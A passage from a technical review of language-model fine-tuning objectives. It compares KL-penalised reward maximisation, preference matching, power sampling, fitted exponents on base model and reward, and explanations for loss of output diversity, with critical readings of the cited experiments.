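| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The standard errors are about 0.1 for reward, 0.25 for distinct kinds and 0.01 for semantic diversity. With the reverse KL penalty, which gives the product, MARA's gains over RLOO are within the noise. With the forward KL, the gains are larger, at about two standard errors. No method restored the semantic diversity that training had removed.

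The third test used a model that writes molecules as strings of characters. The reward combined predicted binding to a protein, similarity to known drugs and whether software could find a way to synthesise the molecule. The goal was to find many different good molecules, and each run could evaluate 10,000. In one task, MARA found 6,834 unique molecules with a reward above 0.80, and the standard algorithm REINVENT found 6,569. Above 0.85, MARA found 1,796 and REINVENT found 1,614, with standard deviations of 210 and 407 over five runs. In a harder task that allowed only one type of chemical reaction, MARA found 5,635 above 0.80 and 1,235 above 0.85, while REINVENT found 5,433 and 1,098.

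These results use one setting of REINVENT's reward weight. Across all three settings, including the two in the appendix, MARA found more molecules in nine of twelve comparisons. In the harder task, REINVENT found at most 1,488 molecules above 0.85, and MARA at most 1,404. Broader measures of structural variety were about the same for both. MARA clearly helps when there are two valid answers that a program can recognise, but its advantage in chat and molecule design is modest.

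### Alignment as learning a distribution

*Beyond RLHF* arrives at almost the same target as Xiao and colleagues, but starts from the ideal model, π*, instead of the reward. If people choose between responses in proportion to π*^γ, the log-odds of choosing a over b are γ·log[π*(a)/π*(b)], so every comparison is evidence about the ideal model's probabilities. This definition of the target uses neither a reward nor a base model. Alignment then means estimating a distribution from data, and one can ask whether the estimate approaches π* as the data grow.

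Standard fine-tuning fails this test. If β stays fixed, the base model continues to influence the policy no matter how many comparisons there are. If β shrinks to zero, the policy collapses onto the highest-scoring response. The proposed correction adds entropy with weight γ:

E[r] + γ·H(π) − β·KL(π‖p).

At β = 0, the optimal policy is proportional to exp(r/γ), which equals π* when the reward is correct. Setting γ = 1 as well gives the preference-matching objective. When β is above zero, the optimal policy still includes the base model, raised to a power between zero and one.

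The guarantee applies at β = 0. With probability at least 1 − δ, the divergence KL(π*‖π), averaged over prompts, is at most a constant times

[log(M/δ) + (C/γ²)·log(N/δ)] / n,

where n is the number of comparisons, M and N are the numbers of candidate policies and reward functions, and C measures how poorly the compared responses represent those that π* would write. Doubling the number of comparisons roughly halves the bound. In a simulation with ten prompts, ten possible tokens and randomly chosen distributions, the error of standard fine-tuning levelled off above zero even with the best β for each n, while the corrected objective kept improving.

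The guarantee assumes that the ideal model is among the candidates, its comparisons follow the formula, training finds the best candidate, and γ is known. The last is needed because comparisons only determine π*^γ, so a sharp ideal model with a small γ and a flatter one with a larger γ can fit the data equally well. The omitted constant also grows exponentially with the range of the candidates' log probabilities. The two 100-token responses discussed earlier differ by 18 in log probability, and e^18 is about 66 million. The theorem therefore establishes the rate of improvement but doesn't guarantee a small error with any realistic amount of data.

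In practice, *Beyond RLHF* restores the penalty for moving away from the base model. On a summarisation task judged by GPT-4, the corrected objective beat human-written references 73% of the time with a 2.8-billion-parameter model and 84% with a 6.9-billion one, compared with 72% and 82% for standard fine-tuning. The spread over three runs was about one percentage point. The paper also replaces the base model in DPO's loss with an explicit KL penalty. With the larger model, this raised the win rate from 55.6% to 59.0% and reduced divergence from the base model from 54 to 24, even though the main loss no longer includes the base model.

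*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) also learns a target distribution, but defines it as p·exp(r/γ), the ordinary product. Choosing to learn a target distribution therefore doesn't settle whether that distribution should include the base model.

### What the base model's ranking contains

The main reply to these proposals is that two responses with the same reward are often not equally good. In open-ended text, the base model's probabilities also reflect fluency and relevance, which the reward may not measure. For example, a check that reads only the final answer to a mathematics problem will pass a clear solution, but also one in broken English, one that changes topic halfway through, and a hundred random words followed by the right number. The filtered model almost never writes the last of these. The ideal MARA policy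 would nearly always write nonsense, because it gives every passing string the same probability and nearly all passing strings are nonsense.

The reward bonus pushes in the same direction during training. If both of the 100-token responses are correct and the more probable one is the anchor, the other receives a bonus of 1.8 points at β = 0.1, which is more than the 1 point for being correct. A policy trained with this bonus could look fine in a short run with a small β, because it starts from fluent text and has little time to drift away.

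Counting strings also distorts preference matching. Suppose people like two opinions equally, but one has a thousand acceptable wordings and the other has ten. If all the wordings have the same reward, q gives the first opinion 99% of the probability, only because there are more ways to say it.

This reply doesn't justify the base model's preference between 1 and 2, or between two equally popular opinions. It is a reason to apply the correction to whole groups of responses, since the equal-probability condition also holds for groups. If the base model answers "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20%, and both are equally good, adding β·log 4 to the reward of every "no" response makes the two answers equally likely. Within each answer, the wordings keep their base proportions, so fluent ones remain more common than clumsy ones.

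*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also corrects at the level of outcomes, dividing each reward by the policy's current probability of the outcome. The policy then learns to produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards, so under a yes-or-no check all correct outcomes become equally likely. A KL penalty can then pull the policy back towards the base model without also having to prevent collapse. The difficulty is deciding when two responses count as the same outcome. A program can compare final numbers or molecules, but for essays or advice someone has to decide which differences matter.

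## Both exponents as weights to be fitted

The base model has an exponent of one in standard fine-tuning and zero in the objectives that stop it from ranking good answers. Wang and colleagues instead treat the base model and the reward as two imperfect sources of information about which response is good, and choose the pair of exponents that works best on a small set of prompts with trusted answers.

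### Deriving the two-exponent policy

Their objective adds one term to reward minus penalty:

J(π) = E[λ·r + (α − 1)·log p] − KL(π‖p).

Since KL(π‖p) is E[log π − log p], this equals E[λ·r + α·log p − log π]. That is the standard objective divided by β, with p^α in place of p. The earlier derivation therefore still applies, and the best policy is p^α·q^λ rescaled to sum to one, whenever that rescaling is possible. In the reward's units, the added term is β·(α − 1)·log p.

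An α of zero again removes the base model's influence, and a very large α leaves only the base model's most probable response. A negative exponent on either source reverses that source's ranking of responses.

With positive exponents, the ratio of λ to α determines which response is most probable, and their overall size determines how often the policy gives that response. Suppose B is the best answer in the four-answer example. A is most probable under the base model and D has the highest reward, but B is most probable under the product whenever λ is between 0.51α and 1.79α. With α = 1, as in standard fine-tuning, B's probability never exceeds 39%. With α = λ = 4 it is 80%, and it approaches 100% as both exponents grow together.

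### Fitting the weights

The calibration procedure needs a gold reward, meaning a trusted measure of the quality that the ordinary reward only approximates. For a mathematics problem it can be a comparison with the known answer. Wang and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Take a few hundred prompts and draw n responses to each from the base model.
2. Record each response's log probability under the base model, its ordinary reward and its gold reward.
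3. Start with α = λ = 1.
4. For each prompt, divide a total share of one among its n responses in proportion to exp[(α − 1)·log p + λ·r]. The exponent on p is α − 1 because drawing the responses from the base model has already supplied one factor of p.
5. Compute the mean gold reward under these shares. If desired, subtract a small penalty for large weights.
6. Adjust α and λ in the direction that raises the result, and return to step 4.

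Wang and colleagues ran 500 rounds of adjustment, which take little compute because they only reweight stored responses and don't generate new ones. To answer a new prompt, one draws a fresh batch of responses from the base model and computes their shares in the same way. One then either samples a response in proportion to its share, which extends a method called soft best-of-n, or takes the response with the largest share. Either way, the answer has to be one of the base model's responses.

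If the pooled score ranks the right answer first on every calibration prompt, no finite weights are optimal. Larger weights always raise the mean gold reward, so the fitted weights grow without limit and the policy approaches one that always gives the same answer to a given prompt. A finite optimum can exist if the pooled score ranks a wrong answer first on some prompts, because large weights concentrate probability on those wrong answers. The penalty on large weights in step 5 keeps the fitted weights finite.

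Fitting the weights to data still requires choosing a goal. Mean gold reward does not measure variety, so the fit will sharpen the policy as far as accuracy allows. Producing answers in proportion to people's preferences would require a different measure in step 5, which would give different exponents from the same data.

### Correlated errors

The same formula works for any number of sources. If their scores are s₁, s₂, …, each a log probability or a reward, the policy is proportional to exp(ω₁s₁ + ω₂s₂ + …). α and λ are then two of the weights ω.

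Wang and colleagues solve a simple case exactly. Every question has two possible answers, and each source i favours the correct one by some log-odds Lᵢ, which is negative when the source is wrong. Assume that across questions these log-odds follow a joint normal distribution with means μ and covariance matrix Σ. The pool's log-odds are then normal too, and if the pool always gives its favoured answer, it is right with probability

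Φ(ω·μ / √(ωᵀΣω)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The fraction is the mean of the pool's log-odds divided by their standard deviation, and it is largest when

ω ∝ Σ⁻¹μ.

If the errors are uncorrelated, each source's weight is its mean divided by its variance, so a source gets more weight if it is right on average and consistent. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change which answer ranks first, so it matters only if the policy samples its answer. In that case, accuracy keeps improving as the multiplier grows.

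Correlated errors limit how much pooling sources can improve accuracy. Suppose every source has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, so that each is right 84% of the time. Four such sources are right 98% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 90% of the time if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, adding more sources can't raise accuracy above 92%. The same limit applies to evidence from raters who share their mistakes.

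Correlation can also give a useful source a negative weight. Suppose one source has a mean of 1 and another a mean of 0.3, both with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The best weights are then proportional to 0.85 and −0.20. The weaker source is right more often than not, but it is most useful for cancelling errors it shares with the stronger one, so the pool subtracts it. The best weights give an accuracy of 85%, compared with 84% for the stronger source alone and 77% for equal weights. A reward model that started as a copy of the base model could well be in this position, so even an informative reward doesn't guarantee a positive λ in the best pool.

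### ScienceQA with an unreliable reward

Wang and colleagues tested the two-exponent policy on science questions with images from the ScienceQA dataset. Each question has two to five possible answers, so they could compute the policy exactly. Their base model was LLaVA-1.5-7B, which reads both images and text. It answered 63.4% of the questions correctly when they sampled from its probabilities, and 66.1% when they always took its most probable option. They used a synthetic reward that rewarded a wrong answer instead of the right one at a rate they chose. They fitted the exponents on 200 questions and tested them on the other 4,041.

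The fitted policy generally did better than either source alone at all levels of reward accuracy. When the reward was nearly always right, the fitted α was close to zero. At middling accuracies α was larger, so the policy relied more on the base model. When reward accuracy was below about 40%, roughly the level of guessing on these questions, the best λ was negative, because the reward pointed to wrong answers reliably enough to help exclude them. When Wang and colleagues required λ to be at least zero, such a reward got no weight and the policy's accuracy fell back to the base model's. With α also fixed at one, this version is essentially HedgeTune, an earlier method for choosing λ.

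Bayes' rule accounts for the change of sign. Suppose that the reward picks the right one of m options with probability a, and otherwise picks each wrong option equally often, regardless of what the base model thinks. If the base model's probabilities are well calibrated, the correct posterior is the product with α = 1 and

λ = log[a·(m − 1)/(1 − a)].

For four options, λ is 1.95 if the reward is right 70% of the time, zero at 25%, and −1.10 at 10%. So α = 1 is special in this ideal case, as the Bayesian reading suggests. A fitted α can differ from 1 because real models are over- or underconfident, their errors overlap with the reward's, and a policy that samples its answers gains accuracy from sharpening.

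The experiment shows that fitting the exponents can compensate for a bad reward if 200 trusted answers are available to reveal that it is bad. It doesn't show how well this works for errors from a real reward model, which may fail on the same questions as the base model.

### GSM8K with four language models

The second experiment used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and had no separate reward model. The pool consisted of four small language models: Gemma-3-1B, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen3-0.6B and Phi-3.5-mini. One model generated up to 200 candidate solutions to each problem, and all four scored them by average log probability per token, which avoids a preference for short solutions. Wang and colleagues fitted the weights on 200 problems and tested them on 1,119, with each model generating the candidates in turn. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over batches of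 20 to 200 candidates.

| Writer | Unaided | Fitted pool, sampled | Fitted pool, top candidate | Best simple rule | All weights equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 59.4 | 55.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 64.2 | 66.0 | 63.2 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 76.1 | 76.9 | 75.5 | 71.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 83.9 | 84.3 | 84.5 | 84.3 |

The "best simple rule" picks the candidate with the highest score, using either a single model's score or the plain sum of all four models' scores, whichever did best.

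The weak writers improve a lot, but most of the gain doesn't require fitted weights. The best simple rule takes Gemma from 43.7% to 59.4%, and fitted weights add another 3.4 points at most. For Phi, the strongest model, fitted weights add nothing over the simple rule. The pool also mostly transfers Phi's judgment to the other models. Phi has a weight of about 34 when Gemma writes and 35 when Qwen2 writes, far above any other model's. Anyone who can run Phi to score Gemma's solutions could use Phi to solve the problems instead and get 81.5%.

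Because the scores are averages per token, the pool isn't exactly a product of powers of the models' probabilities. For a 100-token solution, a weight of 34 on the average is equivalent to an exponent of 0.34 on the probability of the whole solution. When Gemma writes the candidates, its own fitted weight is −0.04, but its total exponent for 100 tokens is still about 0.99, because sampling from Gemma already contributes an exponent of 1. By the same calculation, the exponent on the model that writes the candidates lies between 0.97 and 1.16 in all four cases. The GSM8K results therefore support pooling several models, but they barely test whether α should differ from one.

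The fitted weights don't carry over from one writer to another either. Gemma's weight is −9.4 when Qwen2 is the writer and 4.7 when Phi is. Wang and colleagues also tried weights from the Gaussian formula, using the means and covariances of score differences between correct and incorrect solutions. With Qwen2, Qwen3 and Phi as writers, these weights gave 62.9%, 76.2% and 83.7%, close to the results from the fitted weights. With Gemma as the writer, they gave 43.4%, no better than Gemma unaided. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a covariance matrix so close to singular that inverting it magnifies small errors.

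All of this ran on one desktop computer with a single graphics card. The largest model had 7 billion parameters, and every task had answers that a program could check. It remains untested whether a few hundred trusted examples are enough to weight a reward for helpfulness or safety, where trusted judgments are expensive and disputed.

### Raising the base model to a power alone

Setting λ to zero leaves p^α, a sharpened base model that uses no reward. If this model performed as well as a fine-tuned one, the preference term would add little. Such a match is plausible on reasoning problems because several researchers suspect that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more confident in solutions it could already produce.

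Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed power sampling, which draws responses directly from p^α. This differs from lowering the temperature of each token. Suppose the base model can write only three two-token responses: "ab" with probability 0.44, and "ba" and "bb" with probability 0.28 each. At a token temperature of ½, the probability of starting with "a" is 0.44² / (0.44² + 0.56²), or about 38%. Under p², it is 0.44² / (0.44² + 0.28² + 0.28²), or about 55%. Power sampling thus favours an opening that leads to one very probable response over an opening that leads to several less probable ones. According to *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026), Ji and colleagues showed that each next-token probability under p^α is the low-temperature probability multiplied by a factor for the quality of what can follow.

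Karan and Du's program repeatedly regenerates a response from a randomly chosen point and accepts or rejects the new version according to how probable it is. This takes about nine times as many tokens as ordinary generation. With α = 4, their best setting, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 74.8% of the MATH500 competition problems, compared with 49.6% with ordinary sampling and 78.5% after training with GRPO. On HumanEval, a programming test, power sampling scored 57.3% and the GRPO model scored 53.7%.

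A low token temperature already reached 69.0% on MATH500, so most of the improvement there doesn't require power sampling. Some of the comparisons with GRPO are also easy to win. Power sampling's largest lead, 60 points on HumanEval, came with Phi-3.5-mini, whose score had dropped from 21% to 13% during GRPO training on mathematics. GRPO was ahead for both Qwen models on MATH500, the test closest to its training problems.

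Later tests have been less favourable. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared power sampling at α = 4 with sampling at a token temperature of 0.6. On the same 500 problems, power sampling raised the scores of three base models by 2.4 to 3.5 points, while reinforcement learning raised them by about 13. On AIME, a much harder competition, power sampling brought no consistent gain. With it, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 9.6% on the 2024 problems and 13.8% on the 2025 problems, compared with 10.0% and 9.6% at a token temperature of 0.6 and about 23% on each after reinforcement learning. Power sampling also increased the share of AIME responses that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repeated text is easy to predict, so a target that favours probable strings may also favour repetition.

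Zhang and colleagues then measured how much of the trained model's advantage comes from a few choices. They generated text with the base model, but used the trained model's most likely token wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed, which was at about 4% of positions. Accuracy over four years of AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. When they kept the trained model's opening word but used the base model's most likely token where the two differed, accuracy was 14.7%. Using the base model's most likely token therefore helps somewhat, but it can't replace the information from the reward.

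### What happens when training reaches for the sharpened target

Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, compared the two exponents within one training procedure. They trained the same models towards p^α·exp(λr) for several values of α and λ, where r is 1 for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and 0 otherwise. With λ = 0 the target is the sharpened base model alone. The accuracies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on MATH500 at the end of training, in percent, were:

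| α | λ = 0 | λ = 100 | λ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.3 | 64.0 | 66.9 |
| 1.25 | 61.7 | 64.6 | 66.7 |
| 2 | 61.3 | 63.7 | 66.4 |
| 4 | 19.8 | 19.4 | 65.6 |

The top left entry is the unchanged model. Mild sharpening without a reward improves the model by three points, and strong sharpening severely degrades it. Sharpening hurts Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct more. Without a reward, its score fell from 38% to 18% at α = 2 and to 9% at α = 4, but with λ = 10,000 it reached about 50% at both values of α.

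Mittal and colleagues attribute the collapse to response length. Each additional token can only lower a response's probability, so raising p to a higher power favours short responses, which leave no room to work out the answer. To test this, they changed the calculation so that every response had the same fixed length and ending early gave no advantage. With α = 4 and no reward, the Qwen model then finished at 61.2% instead of 19.8%.

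The size of λ matters so much because it sets β in the bonus β·(α − 1)·log p. At λ = 100, where β is 0.01, this term lowers the score of a worked solution with a log probability of −80 by 0.2 points at α = 1.25, 0.8 at α = 2 and 2.4 at α = 4. A bare guess loses almost nothing. Since a correct answer earns one point, the solution is worth writing at the two lower exponents but not at α = 4. At λ = 10,000 the penalty is only 0.024 points even at α = 4, so the reward dominates. This rough calculation matches the pattern in the table.

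When Mittal and colleagues trained policies towards the base model's most probable responses, accuracy rose early and then fell, while the training objective kept improving. This is good evidence against fully optimising for sharpness, and they conclude that power sampling works partly because limited computing keeps it from reaching its target. Their direct comparison with power sampling is less reliable. At α = 1 their sampler should reproduce the base model, but it scored 47.7% on MATH500 instead of 58.3%, and it was also several points too low for the other two models. The sampler's apparent failure on AIME may partly reflect this discrepancy, although Zhang and colleagues found no consistent gain there with a separate implementation.

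On the evidence so far, fitting α barely helps once the reward has a large weight. With λ = 10,000, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 solved 45.3%, 47.0%, 45.0% and 42.8% of the AIME 2024 problems at α = 1, 1.25, 2 and 4, taking the best checkpoint of each run. α = 1 did best on the 2025 problems, and α = 4 did best on HMMT, another competition. Each AIME has only 30 problems, so a difference of two points is less than one problem. These figures give no evidence that α = 1 is special or that tuning it would have been worth the effort. *Sample Where You Struggle* mentions another method that combines p^α with an external reward, by Markovic-Voronov and colleagues, and criticizes it for depending on a reliable check of the answers.

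### A finite exponent in supervised fine-tuning

The choice of λ also matters before reinforcement learning starts. Models are often first trained on worked demonstrations, with a standard loss that pushes the probability of each demonstrated token towards one. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *GIFT* that this target is the limit of a product policy as λ grows. If the demonstrated token has a reward of 1 and every other token has a reward of 0, a finite λ multiplies the demonstrated token's odds by e^λ and keeps the other tokens in their base proportions, while an infinite λ gives them zero probability. GIFT trains the model to match the finite version so that later reinforcement learning still has alternatives to explore.

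After training on demonstrations and reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 59.6% on six mathematics and programming tests with GIFT and 55.1% with standard training. For Llama-3.1-8B, the averages were 39.1% and 34.1%. Accuracy peaked when the exponent λ was about 20 for Qwen and about 10 for Llama. Zhao and colleagues link Llama's lower value to its tendency to overfit the demonstrations early, and suggest using the onset of overfitting to set an upper bound on λ. The difference is consistent with treating λ as a weight to tune for each model. However, they chose these values in a pilot sweep on mathematical benchmarks, which may have inflated the final scores.

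The explanation is harder to accept at these exponents. At λ = 20 the odds of the demonstrated token rise by a factor of 485 million. A token with a base probability of 1% then has a target of 99.99998%, and one with a base probability of one in a million has a target of 99.8%. These targets are so close to the standard target of 100% that they preserve almost none of the base model's alternatives. At λ = 10 the 1% token still has a target of 99.5%, but the one-in-a-million token has a target of only 2.2%. The method therefore differs from standard training mainly on tokens to which the base model gives extremely low probability. The benefit may come from not forcing the model to learn such tokens, rather than from keeping a broad range of alternatives at every step.

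## Where the loss of diversity comes from

Fine-tuned language models often give less varied answers than their base models. In mathematics and programming, researchers detect this loss by comparing pass@1, the chance that a single response is correct, with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k responses is correct. Fine-tuning usually raises pass@1, but for large k it sometimes lowers pass@k below the base model's score. For example, a base model that solves each of ten problems 5% of the time has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@256 of practically 100%. A fine-tuned model that always solves six of these problems and never solves the other four scores 60% on both.

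The loss of diversity has four main explanations. The target distribution may itself be concentrated on a few responses. The network may be unable to represent the target. Training may collapse before it reaches the target. Human raters may favour typical text, so that the reward adds weight to text that is already likely under the base model.

### What a concentrated target can explain

With graded rewards, the target itself can account for much of the loss of diversity. In the four-answer example, the product's entropy falls to 0.52 at λ = 4. At the very weak penalties that GX-Chen and colleagues discuss, little probability remains on any answer except the top-scoring one.

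With a yes-or-no check, the target keeps all correct responses in their base proportions. It is usually less varied than the base model, but only because the wrong responses are gone.

A concentrated target cannot explain a fall in pass@k. The ideal product multiplies the odds of passing by e^λ on every problem, so its pass rate and pass@k are at least as high as the base model's on every problem. Even a policy that always gives the same correct answer to each problem would have a pass@256 of 100%. If pass@256 falls, the policy must have become less likely to solve some problems, so it is not at its target.

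### A model with 27 sequences

Dymetman built an example small enough to compute everything exactly. The vocabulary consists of the tokens 0, 1 and 2, and every response is three tokens long, so there are 27 possible sequences. A sequence passes if its first and last tokens are the same, which is true of 9 of the 27. The base model chooses each token with mildly uneven probabilities that depend on all earlier tokens, and its samples pass about 35% of the time.

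The trained policy is a bigram model, in which each token depends only on the one before it. It therefore chooses the third token without access to the first, although the check compares the two. The filtered model lies outside this policy class, a situation that statisticians call misspecification. Dymetman maximised the usual objective, reward minus KL penalty, by gradient ascent at several values of λ:

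| λ | Entropy | Most probable sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.52 | 000: 37%, the rest spread over many sequences |
| 5 | 1.10 | 000: 63%, 111: 20%, 222: 14% |
| 10 | 0.22 | 000: 97%, 020: 1.7%, 010: 0.5% |
| 20 | 0.06 | 000: 99.3% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 000: 99.6% |

As λ grows, the trained policy's pass rate approaches 100%, while its entropy falls from about 3.1 near the base model to 0.04. The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0. It gives only about half of its probability to the three sequences with a repeated token, while the trained policy gives almost no probability to the other six correct sequences.

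The same policy class contains policies much closer to the filtered model than the trained policy is. At large λ, the trained policy has a forward divergence KL(filtered‖π) of about 6.3 and a total variation distance of about 0.67. The bigram policy with the smallest forward divergence has 1.0, and the best one that Dymetman found for total variation has 0.37. The first passes only 39% of the time, hardly more than the base model. The second must pass at least 63% of the time, because the filtered model never fails and the policy's failure rate can't exceed its total variation distance from that model. Both are more varied than the trained policy but much less accurate, so few developers would choose them over a policy that nearly always passes.

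The pattern held for eight randomly generated base models. At λ = 50, the mean pass rate was 99.6% and the mean entropy was 0.23. The standard deviation of the entropy was 0.27, so some runs evidently kept more than one sequence.

### Why a weak penalty favours concentration

For two policies π and π′ with pass rates μ and μ′, the objective prefers π′ when

λ·(μ′ − μ) > KL(π′‖p) − KL(π‖p).

The right-hand side is fixed and the left-hand side grows with λ, so any advantage in pass rate, however small, makes the left-hand side larger once the penalty is weak enough.

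Dymetman illustrates this with a base model that has five possible answers, three of them correct. One policy fails 7% of the time but keeps the correct answers in their base proportions. A second fails only 2% of the time but gives the same correct answer in 88% of its responses. Their divergences from the base model are 0.44 and 1.22, so the second policy is better once λ exceeds about 16. The ideal product is better than both, so the comparison matters only if training can't reach it.

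It may well be out of reach for a language model. To write one fixed response, a network only has to make each of its tokens probable after the tokens before it. To match the filtered model, it has to choose every next token with probability

p(token) × P(pass after the token) / P(pass before the token),

where both chances of passing assume that the base model writes the rest. The network therefore needs to know how likely each unfinished response is to succeed. For a hard mathematics problem, that can be about as difficult as solving it. Dymetman also cites results by Lin and colleagues showing that for some base models and simple checks, no model that generates text token by token can match the filtered model.

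### How much of the collapse comes from the policy class

Misspecification explains only part of the collapse in the bigram experiment. A bigram policy chooses the third token based only on the second, without regard to the first. If it always produces correct sequences, each second token can follow only one first token, so the policy can produce at most three different sequences. The restriction to bigrams accounts for the drop from nine correct sequences to three, but not for the drop from three to one.

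| Distribution | Entropy |
|---|---|
| Base model | about 3.1 |
| Filtered model | about 2.0 |
| Any bigram policy that always passes | at most 1.1 |
| Trained bigram policy at λ = 100 | 0.04 |

One bigram policy produces only 000, 111 and 222, in their base proportions. From Dymetman's figures, these sequences have a total probability of about 0.18 under the base model, so this policy's divergence from the base model is −log 0.18, or about 1.7. The trained policy at λ = 100 has a divergence of about 2.1. Both policies pass almost every time, so the three-sequence policy has the higher objective, and gradient ascent did not find the best policy in its class. The last step of the collapse is therefore a failure of training, and Dymetman's main explanation, which is based on misspecification, doesn't cover it.

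A second version of the experiment supports the same conclusion. Dymetman let the third token depend on both earlier ones, so that the policy class contained the filtered model. Gradient ascent from the base model still collapsed at large λ. He attributes this to the strong early pull towards a higher pass rate, which brings the policy close to a single sequence before the KL penalty has much effect. The collapse was much smaller when training started from the solution for a moderate λ. The policy class and objective were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the path of training.

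### Common answers get larger updates

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* describes a mechanism that could produce such a path. Suppose that a policy chooses directly among several outcomes and stores one adjustable score for each, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores. Let A(i) be the reward of outcome i minus the current mean reward. If gradient ascent maximises the mean reward in very small steps, then

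d/dt log[π(i)/π(j)] = π(i)·A(i) − π(j)·A(j).

Each advantage is multiplied by the outcome's probability, because the policy learns more from outcomes it samples more often. If outcomes i and j have the same positive advantage, the more common one grows faster, which increases its lead and makes it grow faster still.

Suppose that two correct answers, which earn the same reward, start with probabilities of 33% and 17%, and a single wrong answer has the remaining 50%. Solving the equation numerically shows that the ratio between the correct answers' probabilities grows from about 2 to about 3.7 when the pass rate reaches 90%, and to about 10 when it reaches 99%.

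Maximising expected return allows collapse, but whether collapse happens depends on how training changes the probabilities, so the paper's argument belongs with training dynamics rather than with the target. The paper concludes that collapse is a structural consequence of this objective, whatever the optimisation algorithm, but its formula doesn't support a claim this broad. The idealised update described earlier, which multiplies each probability by an exponential of its score, maximises the same mean reward and keeps the ratio at 2 throughout. The abstract describes the log ratio as changing linearly with the difference in reward, which is true of that idealised update but not of the formula above.

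A KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the base proportions, but the policy's own probabilities scale that pull too. An answer whose probability has fallen to one in a million gets an update a million times smaller than its penalised score alone would give. A collapsed policy can therefore take a very long time to recover under this kind of gradient ascent, even if its ideal target is varied. This fits Dymetman's finding that the starting point matters.

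### Dividing the reward by the outcome's frequency

The paper's remedy is inverse probability scaling, which divides each reward by the probability of its outcome. It uses the outcome's share of the current group of responses as the probability. If 12 of 16 responses give correct answer A and 4 give correct answer B, each A gets a reward of 1/0.75, or 1.33, and each B gets 1/0.25, or 4. The rewards for each answer then total 16, so the more common answer gets no advantage from its frequency. A lower limit on the share prevents extremely large rewards for rare outcomes.

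In one test, a policy moved through a grid to either of two end points with the same reward. There were 35 routes to the first and 7 to the second. After training with GRPO and an entropy bonus, the policy went to the first nearly every time. A policy that chose uniformly among routes would have gone there 83% of the time, so the number of routes explains only part of the preference. With inverse probability scaling, the policy kept visiting both end points, though it still settled on a few routes to each.

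The largest gains for language models came on HypoSpace, a benchmark of problems with many valid answers. It measures the share of all valid answers that appear among the policy's samples. FlowRL, the second baseline, matches a distribution of rewards.

| Method | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Boolean rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| GRPO with inverse probability scaling | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

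These differences are large, but the 43.9% comes from the best of the 15 combinations of group size and lower limit in the paper's ablation. The other combinations gave between 17.6% and 42.2%, all above GRPO's 16.0%. The 17.6% came from groups of four responses, where frequencies are very crude estimates of probabilities.

In the easier of two tasks, the method also found more molecules with a reward above 0.85 than REINVENT did (1,580 against 418). That baseline may be weak, since REINVENT found 1,614 when GX-Chen and colleagues tested it on what appears to be the same task.

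Inverse probability scaling changes the target from the base proportions to equal probabilities for all correct outcomes. It would therefore find more distinct answers than GRPO in a limited number of samples even if both methods reached their targets perfectly, so these results alone don't establish that popular outcomes crowd out others during training. Sampling the filtered model directly and counting how many valid answers it covers would separate the two effects. If it covered far more than GRPO does, the loss would come from training. If it covered about the same, GRPO would only be reproducing the base model's uneven preferences.

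### Training towards a target with other divergences

An earlier line of research separates the choice of a target from the choice of a divergence. Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, generalised it to any f-divergence, a family that includes the forward and reverse KL. Each member has a convex function f, and the divergence is

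D(π‖target) = Σ target(y)·f(π(y)/target(y)),

plus an extra term if the policy produces responses that the target excludes. Training can minimise any of them by ordinary policy-gradient reinforcement learning on the policy's own samples, with −f′(π(y)/target(y)) as the reward. For the reverse KL, this reward is log[target(y)/π(y)] plus a constant, which gives standard fine-tuning. For the forward KL, it is target(y)/π(y), which is high for responses that the policy produces too rarely.

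All these divergences have the same minimum if the policy class contains the target. Otherwise, their minima can differ. Go and colleagues add that some divergences may also be easier to minimise by gradient steps. They tested four of them on thirteen tasks, including avoiding social bias and writing code that compiles. No divergence was best on every task. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which treats its two arguments symmetrically, often did much better than the forward KL, even when the results were scored by forward KL.

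In that last result, training on another objective gave a lower forward KL than minimising the forward KL directly. This couldn't happen if training always reached the best policy in its class, so the forward-KL runs must have stopped short of their optimum. Limits of the policy class can't explain this, so the choice of divergence must also affect how well training works.

### Aiming at the filtered model

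In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to proving theorems in Lean, where a program can check every proof. They argue that filtering the base model is the right goal, and that the reverse KL makes training lose diversity. Their target is the filtered model itself rather than a product with a finite λ.

They use a family of divergences with one adjustable parameter, which they call α. It has nothing to do with the exponent on the base model, so call it κ here. At κ = 0 the divergence is the forward KL, and as κ approaches 1 it approaches the reverse KL. Training works as follows:

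1. Draw responses to a problem from the current policy and check them.
2. Estimate the base model's pass rate by averaging p(y)/π(y) over the responses, counting failures as zero.
3. For each correct response, divide its base probability by that pass rate to get its probability under the filtered model.
4. Divide this by the response's probability under the policy to get a ratio R. For a failing response, R is zero.
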